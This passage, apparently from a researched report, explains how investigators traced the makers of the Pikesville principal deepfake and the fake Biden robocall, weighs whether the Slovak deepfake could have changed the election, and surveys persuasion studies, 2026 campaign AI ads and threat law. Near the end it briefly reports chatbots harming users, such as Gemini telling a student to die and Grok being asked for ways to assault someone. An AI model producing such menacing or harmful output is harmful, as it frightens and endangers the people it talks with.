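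The Industry Traceback Group (2025) made 5,014 traces in the United States in 2024, more than 800 of them after referrals from law enforcement. Some of these were of swatting calls, so the method can also help find a hoax caller who uses a synthetic voice. The group's director, Bercu (2025), told a Senate committee that traceback had contributed to dozens of civil and criminal enforcement actions.

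An average trace took 4.9 steps from one company to the next. Carriers have to commit to answering each request within 24 hours, so if they all answered on time, most traces would take less than a week. But 77 companies failed to answer three or more requests in 2024. People also posed as legitimate phone companies, and some real companies said they couldn't find the call on their networks. In about 7% of completed traces, a company said somebody had broken into a customer's system or account and used it to make the calls, in which case the trace led to another victim.

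Regulators can be slow to punish companies that don't answer requests. In August 2026, the FCC's *Order* (2026) gave nine such companies two weeks to respond to old requests or explain themselves. If they didn't, other carriers would have to stop accepting their calls. Some of the requests concerned calls made two and a half years earlier, in February 2024.

A successful trace identifies the company that put the call on the network and, if that company cooperates, its customer. It can't establish who made the recording that the customer played. Tracing also can't help with a clip uploaded to X or TikTok, because no phone company carried it.

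A trace has to start from a particular call, so anyone who receives a suspicious call should save the voicemail and write down the date, the exact time, the number that received the call and the number shown on caller ID. An election official who collects these details from several voters gives investigators more than one call to trace.

### The Pikesville recording

The Pikesville recording was first sent by email, so investigators had no phone call to trace. At about 10 p.m. on January 16, 2024, three employees of Pikesville High School in Maryland received an email from an unfamiliar address with an audio file attached. In the recording, a voice that sounded like the principal, Eric Eiswert, complained about "ungrateful Black kids", said that certain Black teachers should never have been hired, and insulted Jewish parents.

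Price (2024), reporting for the Baltimore Sun, used the charging document to describe how the recording spread. A physical education teacher who received it by email sent the file to a student and several news outlets, and the student shared it around the school and on social media. It was online about half an hour after the email. Segelbaum and Griffin (2025) report in *‘Life will never be the same’* that it was all over the internet the next day, including on an Instagram account about crime in Baltimore with about 261,000 followers.

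The school system removed Eiswert from the school. He received threats, including a message that everyone would be better off with him dead and buried, and police had to guard his house. Angry callers overwhelmed the school's front desk. Staff felt unsafe, and some teachers feared that somebody had hidden recording devices in the building. This fear made sense if they believed the clip, because someone would have needed a microphone to record a private conversation.

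When police interviewed Eiswert on January 17, he told them that the clip was AI-generated and that he suspected Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director. The two had been in conflict since late 2023. Eiswert had reprimanded Darien for firing a coach without approval and told him that the school might not renew his contract. Michigan Public's *A Baltimore-area teacher is accused of using AI* reports that in December Eiswert had also begun investigating a $1,916 payment of school money to an assistant soccer coach who, according to police, never did the job. WMAR's *Disgraced ex Pikesville High athletic director sentenced for using AI* reports that elected leaders, school officials and activists kept condemning Eiswert despite his denial.

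Eiswert's suspicion gave the police a lead, but a grievance is weak evidence. The teacher who forwarded the clip told detectives that she also had professional problems with Eiswert and was not renewing her contract. An investigator who relied on motive, or on who had spread the file first, could easily have blamed her. It was easier to check whether the recorded conversation had taken place. The speaker seems to address someone called Kathy, whom many listeners took to be the vice principal, Kathy Albert, and Albert told police that the conversation had never happened.

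Two forensic experts examined the file. The Baltimore Banner reports that Catalin Grigoras, director of the National Center for Media Forensics, found traces of AI-generated content that a person had edited afterwards, adding background noise, apparently to make the clip more realistic. Hany Farid concluded that somebody had manipulated the file and spliced several recordings together. Both could be right if the maker generated the speech in pieces and joined them. Their findings supported Eiswert's denial, but neither expert identified the maker.

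Account records linked the clip to Darien. Over two months, detectives sent subpoenas to Google, AT&T and T-Mobile about the Gmail account used to send it. The account was in the name "TJ Foust", and Darien told police that he knew nothing about it. But the recovery number, which a user gives Google in case they lose access, was his. The internet records led to his grandmother, and according to WMAR, the account was first opened at her home in Los Angeles. Darien was also one of the email's three recipients, so if he sent it, he also sent it to himself.

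Police also cited Darien's use of AI on the school system's network. An IT employee found that he had accessed OpenAI tools and Microsoft's Bing Chat on December 18, December 19 and January 15, the day before the email. This was weak evidence, though it attracted a lot of attention. Both services were already popular, and teachers had many ordinary reasons to use them. A chatbot could have helped write the script, but the published accounts don't include what he asked, and the cloned voice came from another service.

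That service left much better evidence. Darien had paid for a voice-cloning subscription through PayPal, and detectives traced his use of it to his home internet address. They had a warrant for his phone but couldn't unlock it for nine months. The phone contained recordings of a private conversation with Eiswert in 2023, and Darien had uploaded parts of them to the cloning service. Investigators also found that he had uploaded a file called "Pikesville Principal Being Racist.mp3" to his Gmail account.

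| Evidence | What it connected | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use on the school network | Darien and two AI services | What he used them for |
| Recovery number | The sender's account and Darien's phone | Whether someone else had entered his number |
| Internet records | The account and his grandmother's home | Who had used the connection |
| Payment for voice cloning | Darien and a suitable tool | Whether he made this clip with it |
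| Upload of the private conversation | Darien's phone, Eiswert's voice and the tool | Very little |

Each of the first four items could have an innocent explanation, but those explanations are much less plausible together, because someone framing Darien would have needed his phone number, his grandmother's internet connection and his PayPal account. The uploaded conversation is stronger evidence still, because it took place privately in Eiswert's office and Darien had the recording.

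Police arrested Darien on April 25, 2024, at Baltimore's airport, where he was about to board a flight to Houston. Officers stopped him because of the way he had packed a gun in his checked luggage, and then found the warrant for his arrest. The police chief said his officers had planned to serve the warrant that day anyway, and that he didn't know whether Darien was fleeing. The charges were theft, disrupting school activities, retaliating against a witness and stalking. Darien later conceded in a plea that prosecutors could prove the disruption charge, but he did not admit guilt.

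### The Biden robocall

The fake Biden message went out by phone on the evening of January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's primary. The cloned voice told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", implying that they couldn't vote in both. The caller ID displayed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. The former chair was at dinner when confused strangers began calling back. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reports that the former chair complained to the state attorney general the next morning. The attorney general's office announced an investigation that day.

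Two call-monitoring companies, YouMail and Nomorobo, helped the New Hampshire attorney general's office find specific calls, and the office asked the Industry Traceback Group to trace them. The trace led to Lingo Telecom, the carrier through which many of the calls had entered the phone network, and Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation of Texas. The attorney general announced on February 6, in the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024), that his office had identified Life Corporation and its owner, Walter Monk, as the source of the calls.

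Calling Life the "source" was accurate for the phone traffic but easy to misread, because Life had not written the message. It told the FCC that Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership, had used its equipment to place the calls for a client, the political consultant Steve Kramer. A reporter might well have presented Monk as the mastermind, particularly since the FCC had cited Life in 2003 over apparently illegal prerecorded calls, as WSHU's *NH attorney general, FCC trace AI robocalls impersonating Biden* notes. But the attorney general said in his statement that his office was still investigating whether Life had worked for other people, which left open the possibility that someone else was responsible.

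The phone network's system for verifying caller ID had made the calls look more trustworthy. When a carrier puts a call on the network, it signs it with one of three ratings. An A means the carrier knows the customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't verified that right, and a C means it has no relationship with whoever started the call. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) found that Lingo had signed 3,978 of the calls with an A. Lingo relied on a one-page form from 2021 in which Life promised to check its customers' numbers. Traceback still worked because it follows each company's record of who handed over the call rather than the displayed number.

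Meanwhile Pindrop, a company that sells deepfake detection, tried to identify the voice tool. It filtered a 39-second recording of the call, divided it into quarter-second segments, and compared their sound patterns with those of 122 speech systems. Balasubramaniyan (2024), in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*, reported a 99% likelihood that the maker had used ElevenLabs "or a TTS [text-to-speech] system using similar components". Companies can build different products from the same components, so the maker may have used a tool other than ElevenLabs.

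ElevenLabs' classifier produced contradictory results. When Pindrop used it, it gave an 84% probability that the voice was made with ElevenLabs' tool. Tuquero ran a copy from the attorney general's office through the same classifier in March and got 2%, or "very unlikely" (*AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*, 2024). The two may have used different files, and compression can remove the patterns that the classifier looks for. Fortune (2024) reports that a moderator on ElevenLabs' support channel said the classifier needs the raw file, while investigators at first had only recordings of the phone call. A negative result on a phone recording is therefore very weak evidence about which tool made the voice.

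On January 26, five days after the calls, ElevenLabs banned the account that had made the audio. The company had apparently identified the account from its own records, which outside experts couldn't do from the sound. Yet on February 6 the attorney general's office still couldn't confirm that the maker had used ElevenLabs. The public record doesn't show whether or when investigators received the company's information.

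The account belonged to Paul Carpenter, a street magician in New Orleans who experimented with AI. He became nervous after learning about the criminal investigations and, according to CKOM, contacted an NBC reporter. NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024), published on February 23, describes the evidence he brought: text messages, call logs, records of $150 in Venmo payments, and what he said was the original audio file, which was clearer and more complete than the recordings of the call. He also showed that ElevenLabs had closed his account. Carpenter said he had thought Kramer worked for the people whose voices he was imitating, and that he didn't know how Kramer would use the audio.

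Kramer publicly took responsibility three days later. He told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2024), that he had wanted to warn people about AI, not influence the primary. Investigators probably knew his name well before that. When the FCC names Kramer as the client, it cites Life's February 7 answer to a subpoena. If that answer contained his name, investigators had it more than two weeks before Carpenter's story appeared.

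The FCC reconstructed the weekend from emails and texts. At 8:57 a.m. on Saturday, January 20, Kramer emailed Carpenter a script, and by 10:13 Carpenter had sent back two versions of the audio. Kramer's father paid Carpenter that day. Kramer then sent Voice Broadcasting the audio, a list of voters, the time to call and the number to display on caller ID, which Kramer had found in a public campaign filing. By 7:12 on Sunday evening the company had placed 9,581 calls.

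After the news broke, Kramer texted Carpenter a link to an article with the message "Shhhhhhh". According to Carpenter, Kramer also told him that nobody could trace a spoofed call and that he should delete their emails. Kramer was wrong about the trace. Carpenter deleted the emails, but this made little difference because Kramer had to hand over copies under subpoena, and Life produced the messages to Voice Broadcasting.

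On May 23, 2024, the New Hampshire attorney general announced 13 felony charges of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanor charges of impersonating a candidate, one of each for each of 13 voters who had received the call (New Hampshire Department of Justice, *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls*, 2024). Prosecutors therefore needed evidence from individual recipients as well as the total from the phone records, which is another reason for voters to save such messages.

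### What solved both cases

Both investigations relied on records of ordinary activity, such as sending an email, paying for a service or hiring a company to make calls. Neither depended on recognising the tool from the sound. American companies that had to answer subpoenas held the records, which were in the name of the maker, a relative or someone who worked with him. The two men had little control over the evidence against them because other people and companies had copies of it.

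People who knew the maker were just as important. Eiswert could suggest a suspect on the first day because few of his colleagues had both a serious quarrel with him and a recording of his voice. In New Hampshire, Carpenter could explain how he had made the audio and who had asked for it. Reporters can find a nervous collaborator, as NBC did, even though they can't subpoena Google.

A more careful maker would have left fewer records in a traceable name and involved fewer people who could talk. Investigators might then have proved that the Pikesville clip was fake without being able to charge anyone. Solved cases therefore overrepresent careless makers, and the Darien and Kramer cases don't show that people who make fakes are generally easy to catch.

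### Fakes with no known maker

No one seems to have publicly identified who made two of the best-known election fakes of 2023. Rosenworcel (2024) described both in *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel*. In a manipulated recording from Slovakia, an opposition candidate appeared to support election fraud and a higher price for beer. In a clip from Nigeria, a presidential candidate appeared to plan to rig the vote. PolitiFact traced a 2025 recording of JD Vance complaining about Elon Musk back to TikTok but did not name its maker.

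These cases are harder partly because a national politician has millions of opponents, at home and abroad, with access to hours of recorded speech, whereas a school principal may have a handful of serious enemies at work. Such clips also tend to spread through social media, so investigators have no phone carrier to start from. The platform may know which account posted a clip first, but if the account holder got it from a stranger, investigators have to start again with another company, perhaps in a country whose courts won't help them.

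The clip of Karen Bass poses the same difficulty. MyNewsLA reports that the page VeniceIntel posted it but doesn't say who made it. If someone sent the page the file, its operators can refuse to identify the sender to a journalist, but police with a legal basis for an investigation could demand the sender's account details.

When none of this produces a name, asking who benefited can cast suspicion on people without evidence that they were involved. In New Hampshire, suspicion would have fallen on the campaign of Dean Phillips, Biden's rival in the primary. It would have seemed even more justified once Kramer was named, because the Phillips campaign had paid him $259,946 in December and January for work that included getting the candidate on the ballot in other states. But the campaign denied any involvement, Kramer said it hadn't known, and NBC News found no evidence that it had directed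 him to make or send the call.

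## Judging whether a fake voice changed votes

A fake can affect an election whether or not anyone finds its maker, but it is easy to overestimate the effect. News reports often merge four quantities:

- how many people the fake reached
- how many of them believed it
- how many changed their opinion of the politician
- how many changed their vote or stayed home

The number of people affected usually shrinks at each step between hearing a fake and voting differently. Suppose 100,000 people hear a fake, half believe it, a fifth of the believers think worse of the candidate, and a tenth of those vote differently. The fake has then changed the votes of 1,000 people, or 1% of its audience. These shares are invented, but the real number is also likely to shrink a lot, because many people who hear a damaging clip would never have voted for its target.

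Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Walker (2026), in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, that a fake can leave voters with negative feelings about a politician even if they recognise it as synthetic. A fake that misleads voters about voting rules may also keep them at home without changing their opinion of anyone.

Usually the only public number is a count of views, which differs from the number of people who heard the clip because one person can view it several times and private messages and emails leave no public count. To measure belief or opinion, researchers need a survey, preferably one that compares people who heard the fake with similar people who didn't. Ballots are secret, so researchers have to infer how many votes changed.

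### How many votes the Slovak fake needed

The best-known claim that a deepfake swung an election concerns Slovakia. On September 28, 2023, two days before the parliamentary election, a video circulated in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová. The video showed a still picture of the two, with subtitles and poor sound. Both quickly denied it was authentic. Progressive Slovakia then lost to Smer, the party of the pro-Russian former prime minister Robert Fico.

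*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) traced how the video spread. Štefan Harabin, a former head of the Supreme Court, shared it on Telegram just after noon, and about 13,000 users viewed it there. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook at around 3 p.m., where it got about 50,000 more views. Robert Barca, a fact-checker at the news agency AFP, put the total at more than 100,000.

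A much higher figure appears in The Times' *Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?* (2023). Tomas Krissak, who works for a Slovak company that tracks disinformation, told the newspaper that "hundreds of thousands" had heard the clip. The article doesn't explain how he got that figure. He could still be right, because people also shared the clip in chain emails and private messages that Barca couldn't count.

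Smer won 681,017 votes and Progressive Slovakia 533,136, a difference of 147,881, according to official results reproduced by the Fondation Robert Schuman, a French research foundation. Each voter who switches from one party to the other changes the difference by two, since one party loses a vote and the other gains it. The fake would have had to switch at least 73,941 voters to Smer to take first place from Progressive Slovakia. If it only kept the party's supporters at home, it would have had to discourage at least 147,882 of them from voting.

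But Fico governed because he formed a coalition with Hlas and the Slovak National Party (SNS), not because Smer finished first. The three parties had 79 of the 150 seats, three more than the minimum for a majority. Slovakia divides seats in proportion to votes among the parties that reach a threshold, which is 5% for a single party, according to *Electoral Bulletins of the European Union*. If 49,386 of Smer's voters had chosen Progressive Slovakia instead, applying the seat formula to the official results would give the three parties 75 seats, one short of a majority.

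SNS had 5.62% of the vote, so it would have lost all ten of its seats if 18,601 of its voters had picked another party. Without SNS, Smer and Hlas would have been short of a majority.

The table compares these numbers with two possible audiences. The first is 100,000 voters, which assumes that each view Barca counted came from a different voter. The second is 300,000 people, which is one reading of "hundreds of thousands".

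| Result without the fake | What the fake must have done | Voters needed | Share of 100,000 | Share of 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Slovakia comes first | Switched its voters to Smer | 73,941 | 74% | 25% |
| Progressive Slovakia comes first | Kept its supporters at home | 147,882 | Impossible | 49% |
| Fico's coalition is one seat short | Switched Progressive Slovakia's voters to Smer | 49,386 | 49% | 16% |
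| SNS wins no seats | Switched other parties' voters to SNS | 18,601 | 19% | 6% |

All these shares are very high for a single message. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested political advertisements in 59 experiments with about 34,000 Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, an advertisement changed vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points. At that rate, it would shift about 2,100 votes among 300,000 listeners. A fake scandal may well be more powerful than an ordinary advertisement, but this one would have had to be about 35 times as powerful to cost Progressive Slovakia first place, and about nine times as powerful to get SNS into parliament.

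Even a different seat count might not have changed the government. Hlas could have joined Progressive Slovakia and two smaller parties in a coalition with 82 seats. Hlas hadn't ruled this out after the election, but it chose Fico.

### The dispute over the Slovak result

The fake can't explain why the exit polls differed from the count, though that difference caused much of the suspicion. The polls put Progressive Slovakia several points ahead, but Smer won by five. Exit polls question people who have already voted, so if the fake had changed their votes, it would have changed their answers too.

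*Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) suggests that distrustful Fico supporters were unwilling to talk to pollsters. Tomas Valasek, vice-president of Progressive Slovakia, gave The Times the same explanation. He also said his party's analysis suggested it had done better than Smer at winning undecided voters in the last days. His account is fairly good evidence, since a losing party has an obvious motive to blame a fake.

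De Nadal and Jančárik call the idea that a deepfake swung the election "reductive". They point to years of pro-Kremlin disinformation, Slovaks' growing weariness with the war in Ukraine, and a government that only 18% of the population trusted. More than half of Slovaks already believed false stories about election manipulation. This probably made the fake easy to believe, but it also meant that the recording could do little to change the minds of many who believed it. Krissak found that the fake spread especially in Telegram channels that usually supported Fico's party, where Šimečka had few votes to lose.

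The strongest remaining possibility is that the fake brought out people who already disliked Šimečka. Veronika Hincova Frankovska, of the fact-checking organisation Demagog SK, raised this with The Times. Afifi's *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* goes further, asserting that the fake played a key role in galvanising disenchanted voters, but concedes that the analysis is speculative because data is lacking. Putting Smer first this way would have required the fake to bring out 147,882 people who had planned to stay home, because each additional Smer voter changes the difference by only one.

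De Nadal and Jančárik give good reasons to doubt that the fake was decisive, but neither they nor anyone else in this dispute has measured its effect. The fake is very unlikely to have cost Progressive Slovakia first place. It may have moved a few hundred votes or a few thousand, and there isn't enough evidence to tell which.

### New Hampshire

The arithmetic is much easier for the robocall that imitated Joe Biden. Steve Kramer's contractor placed 9,581 calls. Biden was not on the ballot but received about 79,000 write-in votes. Dean Phillips, who came second, received about 24,000 votes.

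The margin was about 55,000 votes. If every call had reached a different voter and persuaded them to stay home, the lost votes would have been less than a fifth of the margin. Most of them would probably have been votes for Biden, so he would have won by more without the call.

The call may still have kept some people at home. New Hampshire records who has voted, so an investigator with Kramer's call list could compare turnout among the people on it with that of similar voters he didn't call. If turnout was five percentage points lower among those on the list, the call kept about 480 people from voting in the primary. That would be a serious harm even though it couldn't have changed the winner.

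### Whether a recording persuades more than text

Experiments give less support than one might expect to the idea that hearing a politician say something shocking is more persuasive than reading about it.

The most direct test is Barari, Lucas and Munger's *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025). In a study of about 5,700 Americans, the researchers presented invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren as deepfake video, audio or text. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed the scandal had happened, but the audio and text were about as convincing. An impressionist supplied the voice, so the study did not test a modern voice clone. Still, the result suggests that a made-up headline can mislead people nearly as well for almost no money.

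In *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) gave 7,609 Americans a political video, a transcript of it or neither. None of the 72 videos were deepfakes. Participants were more likely to believe that an event had happened if they saw the video. But the video changed their attitudes only slightly more than the transcript did, so a format can increase belief with little effect on opinions.

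A fake may also hurt a politician but not the politician's party. Dobber and colleagues (2021) showed some of their 278 Dutch participants a deepfake in which a Christian Democratic leader seemed to joke about the crucifixion. Those participants liked the politician less, but their attitude toward his party did not change significantly. This matters for Slovakia, where voters choose a party list.

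The format may matter more once the politician responds. In the experiments on the liar's dividend, false denials worked on people who had read about a scandal but had little effect on those who had watched it. If this also holds for fakes, a truthful denial could work less well against a recording than against a rumour. Barari and colleagues did not test what happens after a denial.

More recent claims of persuasion are often vague. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) cites strategists and experts who think deepfake campaign advertisements are effective. It also cites a 2025 study in the *Journal of Creative Communications*, which found that people struggle to identify deepfake videos and that the videos affect their opinions. The article doesn't give the study's sample or the size of the effect. A real effect on opinion can still be far too small to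 decide an election, and strategists who sell campaign advice aren't neutral judges of whether advertising works.

Most of these experiments also measure reactions soon after participants see the material. Voters may pay less attention at home and forget a clip before election day. But an experiment that shows a fake once doesn't measure the effect of friends repeating it for a week.

### Surveys of election deepfakes

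A researcher can also collect many election deepfakes and ask what people used them for. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) did this for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, using 2024 cases gathered by *Wired*. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. They argued that people who made the deceptive deepfakes could have produced similar content cheaply without AI, and that demand for false stories mattered more than the tools for making them.

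This is a useful corrective to the predictions of that year, but it has two weaknesses. *Wired* could include only cases that somebody had noticed, so it could easily have missed a fake phone call to a few hundred voters. Also, a similar message isn't always an equally good substitute. Kramer could have hired an impressionist to imitate Biden, but the extra expense or time might have put him off.

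According to Michigan Public's *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024*, the expected wave of deceptive, targeted deepfakes didn't really arrive, and people in many countries used AI most visibly to make memes and other material without hiding its origin. Forensics expert Hany Farid said that AI fakes had not changed the outcome of the US election but had affected people's thinking. Zeve Sanderson of New York University cautioned that people might have used AI in ways that were harder to detect.

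A November 2025 study cited by PolitiFact found that campaigns were wary of generative AI because they expected the media and the public to react badly. They have since become much less hesitant to use it. Researchers at Wesleyan University had found 33 AI-generated advertisements by May 2026 and 164 by early September, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). By October 11 they had found 220, on which campaigns and political groups had spent $137 million, according to Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026).

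The researchers followed news coverage, searched for AI disclaimers and looked for signs of AI in the advertisements they already tracked. They call the total an undercount, and their search was likely to miss convincing fakes that had no disclaimer. The total includes any advertisement that someone generated or enhanced with AI, not just deepfakes. Some of the increase reflects the approach of the election.

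These surveys are good evidence that campaign use of AI has grown since 2024, but they don't measure persuasion, and neither does the Brazilian study of viral political deepfakes. In September, *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that it was still unclear whether the ads would turn out voters.

Some commentators have used election results to judge whether AI videos sway voters. Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, became known for AI videos, including one of himself as Batman. Scher (2026), in *The Defeat of Spencer Pratt Is a Defeat of AI Slop*, took his loss as a sign that such videos get views but not votes. Amos (2026), in *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*, adds Steve Hilton, who appeared as a gladiator and lost the race for governor of California. But Pratt and Hilton might have done even worse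 without the videos, so their two defeats are weak evidence that AI advertising fails.

### Open campaign use and covert deception

Known campaigns or political groups published most of the prominent American examples from 2026 under their own names, unlike the Slovak video and the Biden call. In such cases, it helps to ask separately whether the audience can tell who is responsible and whether it can tell that the speech is synthetic.

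In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, published a video of an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas. The fake Talarico recites posts that the real one wrote years ago, including one that calls radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. He also seems to admire the posts, adding "So true." Reuters describes the "AI-generated" label in the corner as easy to miss.

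The committee replied to criticism by saying Democrats were panicking over Talarico's "own words". That defence is partly fair because he did write the posts. But he never recorded the video, and the performance makes him look pleased with statements he might now phrase differently or regret. Checking only whether the quotation is accurate would miss this. If the words alone were the problem, showing the original posts on screen would have been just as damaging.

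Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, later released an AI video of his own. According to Walker, it combined Talarico's remarks about sex, God and Christianity, changed some of the wording and removed context. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thought Paxton would probably have been better off just using the real quotations, since many voters on both sides distrust AI. If Kreps is right, a deepfake can lose votes for the campaign that uses it, and an estimate of its effect has to subtract those losses.

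Political advertisements differ in whether they disclose their use of AI and in what they use it to show. Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, ran deepfake advertisements showing Georgia senator Jon Ossoff getting beauty treatments. It didn't disclose the AI, and Georgia law doesn't require disclosure. A super PAC in Michigan included both a written and a spoken disclosure in an advertisement that invented a family photo of the Democratic candidate Abdul El-Sayed. The Michigan group was more open about its methods, but its invention could be just as unfair. Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University researcher who has studied thousands of deepfakes, told Reuters that disclaimers don't seem to stop false advertisements from persuading people.

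A fake can also seem more credible because it includes footage from a real broadcast. In February 2026 the Republican committee of Loudoun County, Virginia, mixed genuine footage of Governor Abigail Spanberger's televised response to President Trump with AI-generated video in which she appears to promise "free stuff for illegals". The insults are so crude that most viewers would probably recognise the joke. A subtler version could be more misleading, because a viewer who remembers the real speech would recognise most of the footage. Anyone checking a supposed news clip should therefore compare all of it with the original broadcast.

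Nithya Raman's campaign complained to regulators on October 26, as Seedorff reported. The AI voice of Raman was on a phone line run by Thrive LA, a super PAC that backed Mayor Karen Bass. IANS's *Indian American Nithya Raman faces DSA rift, Caruso snub* (2026) reports that signs advertised the number as "Nithya Raman Realty" and that callers heard a voice speaking as the candidate. When FOX 11 called, the voice said, "I'm as imaginary as my campaign promises."

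Ana Dahan, Thrive LA's executive director, called the line political satire that nobody would mistake for a real person. Raman's campaign said the group was deceiving voters and hiding who had paid. Both could be partly right, because anyone who listens can tell from the joke that the voice is fake, but someone who only sees the sign might think Raman sells property. The complaints were still allegations when IANS reported on them.

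The phone line's reach should be easy to establish because Thrive LA or its phone company should know how many people called. An effect on the polls would be much harder to find. Raman led Bass by 39% to 28% in a September poll, with 33% undecided. On the day of the complaints, Rick Caruso, who had lost to Bass in 2022, endorsed her, and national leaders of the Democratic Socialists of America took a step towards withdrawing the organisation's support for Raman. If Raman's support in the polls had dropped that week, nobody could have said how much of the drop the phone line caused.

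A fake that its maker discloses can still deceive people as it spreads. In July 2024 Elon Musk shared a parody advertisement that used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, without telling his followers that its maker had posted it as a parody. A reporter should therefore look at the version most people saw as well as the original. If somebody cropped the label out of the Talarico video and reposted it, people who saw only the copy would not see the committee's disclosure.

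### When a small effect is enough

There is a strong case that fake voices rarely matter in national elections. Campaign messages usually have small effects, recordings seem to persuade only slightly more than text, and many of the people who hear a fake have already decided how to vote. Voters also have years of other information about a famous politician.

These arguments are weaker for local races. Suppose a candidate for a town council wins by 60 votes after 3,000 voters hear a fake. If the fake switched just 31 of them, about 1%, it changed the winner. In general, the share of listeners who must switch is a little more than

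margin / (2 × listeners)

and the share who must stay home is roughly twice that. Voters also know much less about a council candidate than about a president, so one recording could make up a large part of what they know. A small town may have no reporter to check it, either.

Late release helps a fake in any race. In Slovakia, the police posted a general warning about fake recordings within about an hour of Marček's posts, and AFP published its finding that evening. But the fake had appeared during the two-day silence before the vote, when the media could not discuss developments in the election. A late fake has less time to spread, though, so the date alone isn't enough to judge how much damage it did. It is more informative to compare when people saw the fake with when they saw the correction.

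A fake that discourages voting can also succeed more easily than one that attacks a candidate. The Biden call could work without making anyone dislike him. It only had to convince his supporters that voting in January would prevent them from voting in November, and some may have been glad of a reason to stay home. A correction from an election official should help more here than in a scandal, because voters have little reason to keep believing a mistake about the rules. An official who learns of such a call should therefore publish the correct rule immediately, without waiting to find out who made the recording.

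A fake can also do serious harm without changing any votes. Tódová was not a candidate, but the video made her seem to be conspiring in electoral fraud. She told The Times that her friends and readers realised it was fake, while supporters of Smer and the far right thought it was real. A candidate in her position also loses days of campaigning to denying the fake, and the school principal in Pikesville needed police protection although no election was involved. A journalist can report such harm without claiming that the fake changed a result.

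## Which laws apply and what courts have done

Most people charged over AI threats and fakes were accused of breaking laws written for letters, phone calls or schools. How well those laws fit depends on the kind of case.

| Kind of case | Laws that may apply | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot writes something menacing that nobody asked for | Civil suits against the company, for example over a defective product | No person meant to threaten anyone |
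| Someone sends a threat made with AI | Laws on threats, stalking and harassment | Proving what the sender had in mind |
| Someone types a threat only to a chatbot | Threat laws, in some states | Whether the user has sent the threat to anyone |
| Someone fakes a person's voice | Defamation, stalking, forgery or impersonation | Finding the maker and fitting the fake to an offence |
| Someone plays a fake voice in a robocall | Rules on robocalls and caller ID, and laws against deceiving voters | Fitting the call to each law, and collecting fines |

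### When a threat is a crime

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much violent talk, but not a "true threat". *CS/HB 921 Electronic Threats* (2021), a Florida House of Representatives staff analysis of a bill, defines a threat as a statement meant to communicate an intent to commit unlawful violence against a particular person or group. Telling a friend "I am going to kill you for showing up late" is not a true threat.

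Prosecutors must also prove the speaker's state of mind. Colorado had convicted a man of stalking the musician Coles Whalen through online messages, judging them only by how a reasonable person would take them. The US Supreme Court vacated the conviction in 2023. According to *Counterman v. Colorado (2023)*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, a state must now prove recklessness, meaning that the speaker "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would view the messages as threatening violence.

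The Florida Department of Law Enforcement's *Florida Case Law Update 24-01* (2023), a legal bulletin for police officers, compares recklessness with three other states of mind. Suppose a man sends his neighbour an AI-generated picture of her house on fire. He acts with purpose if he wants her to see it as a threat, and with knowledge if he is practically certain that she will. He is reckless if he realises she may well see it that way and sends it anyway. He is only negligent if he doesn't realise this but a reasonable person would have, and after *Counterman* negligence is not enough to convict him.

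AI can make this easier to prove. Someone who asks a chatbot to make a message "as frightening as possible" has left written evidence of their purpose, which someone who writes a threatening letter by hand rarely does. The people who publicly asked Grok for ways to assault Will Stancil would also find it hard to claim they never imagined he might feel threatened.

Gemini had no state of mind that a court could examine when it told a student to die, so there was no true threat. Anyone who wants to hold Google responsible has to bring a civil suit, which at least some courts allow. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss product liability and wrongful death claims against the developers of the Character.AI chatbot on free-speech grounds. The ruling let the case continue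 but did not decide who was right. A student who was badly frightened but not physically hurt would have a much weaker claim than a bereaved family.

Companies are contesting these theories. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT isn't a product. The first argument would help little in a case like Gemini's, where the complaint is about the chatbot's own words and no third party committed a crime, but a court could still accept the second.

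### Whether a private chat counts as sent

The woman whom Florida deputies arrested over her messages to Claude is charged under a statute that dates from 1913. The current text, the Florida Senate's *Written or electronic threats to kill, do bodily injury* (2024), makes it a felony to "send, post, or transmit" a written threat to kill or injure another person or to carry out a mass shooting "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". The question is whether text typed privately to a chatbot meets that description.

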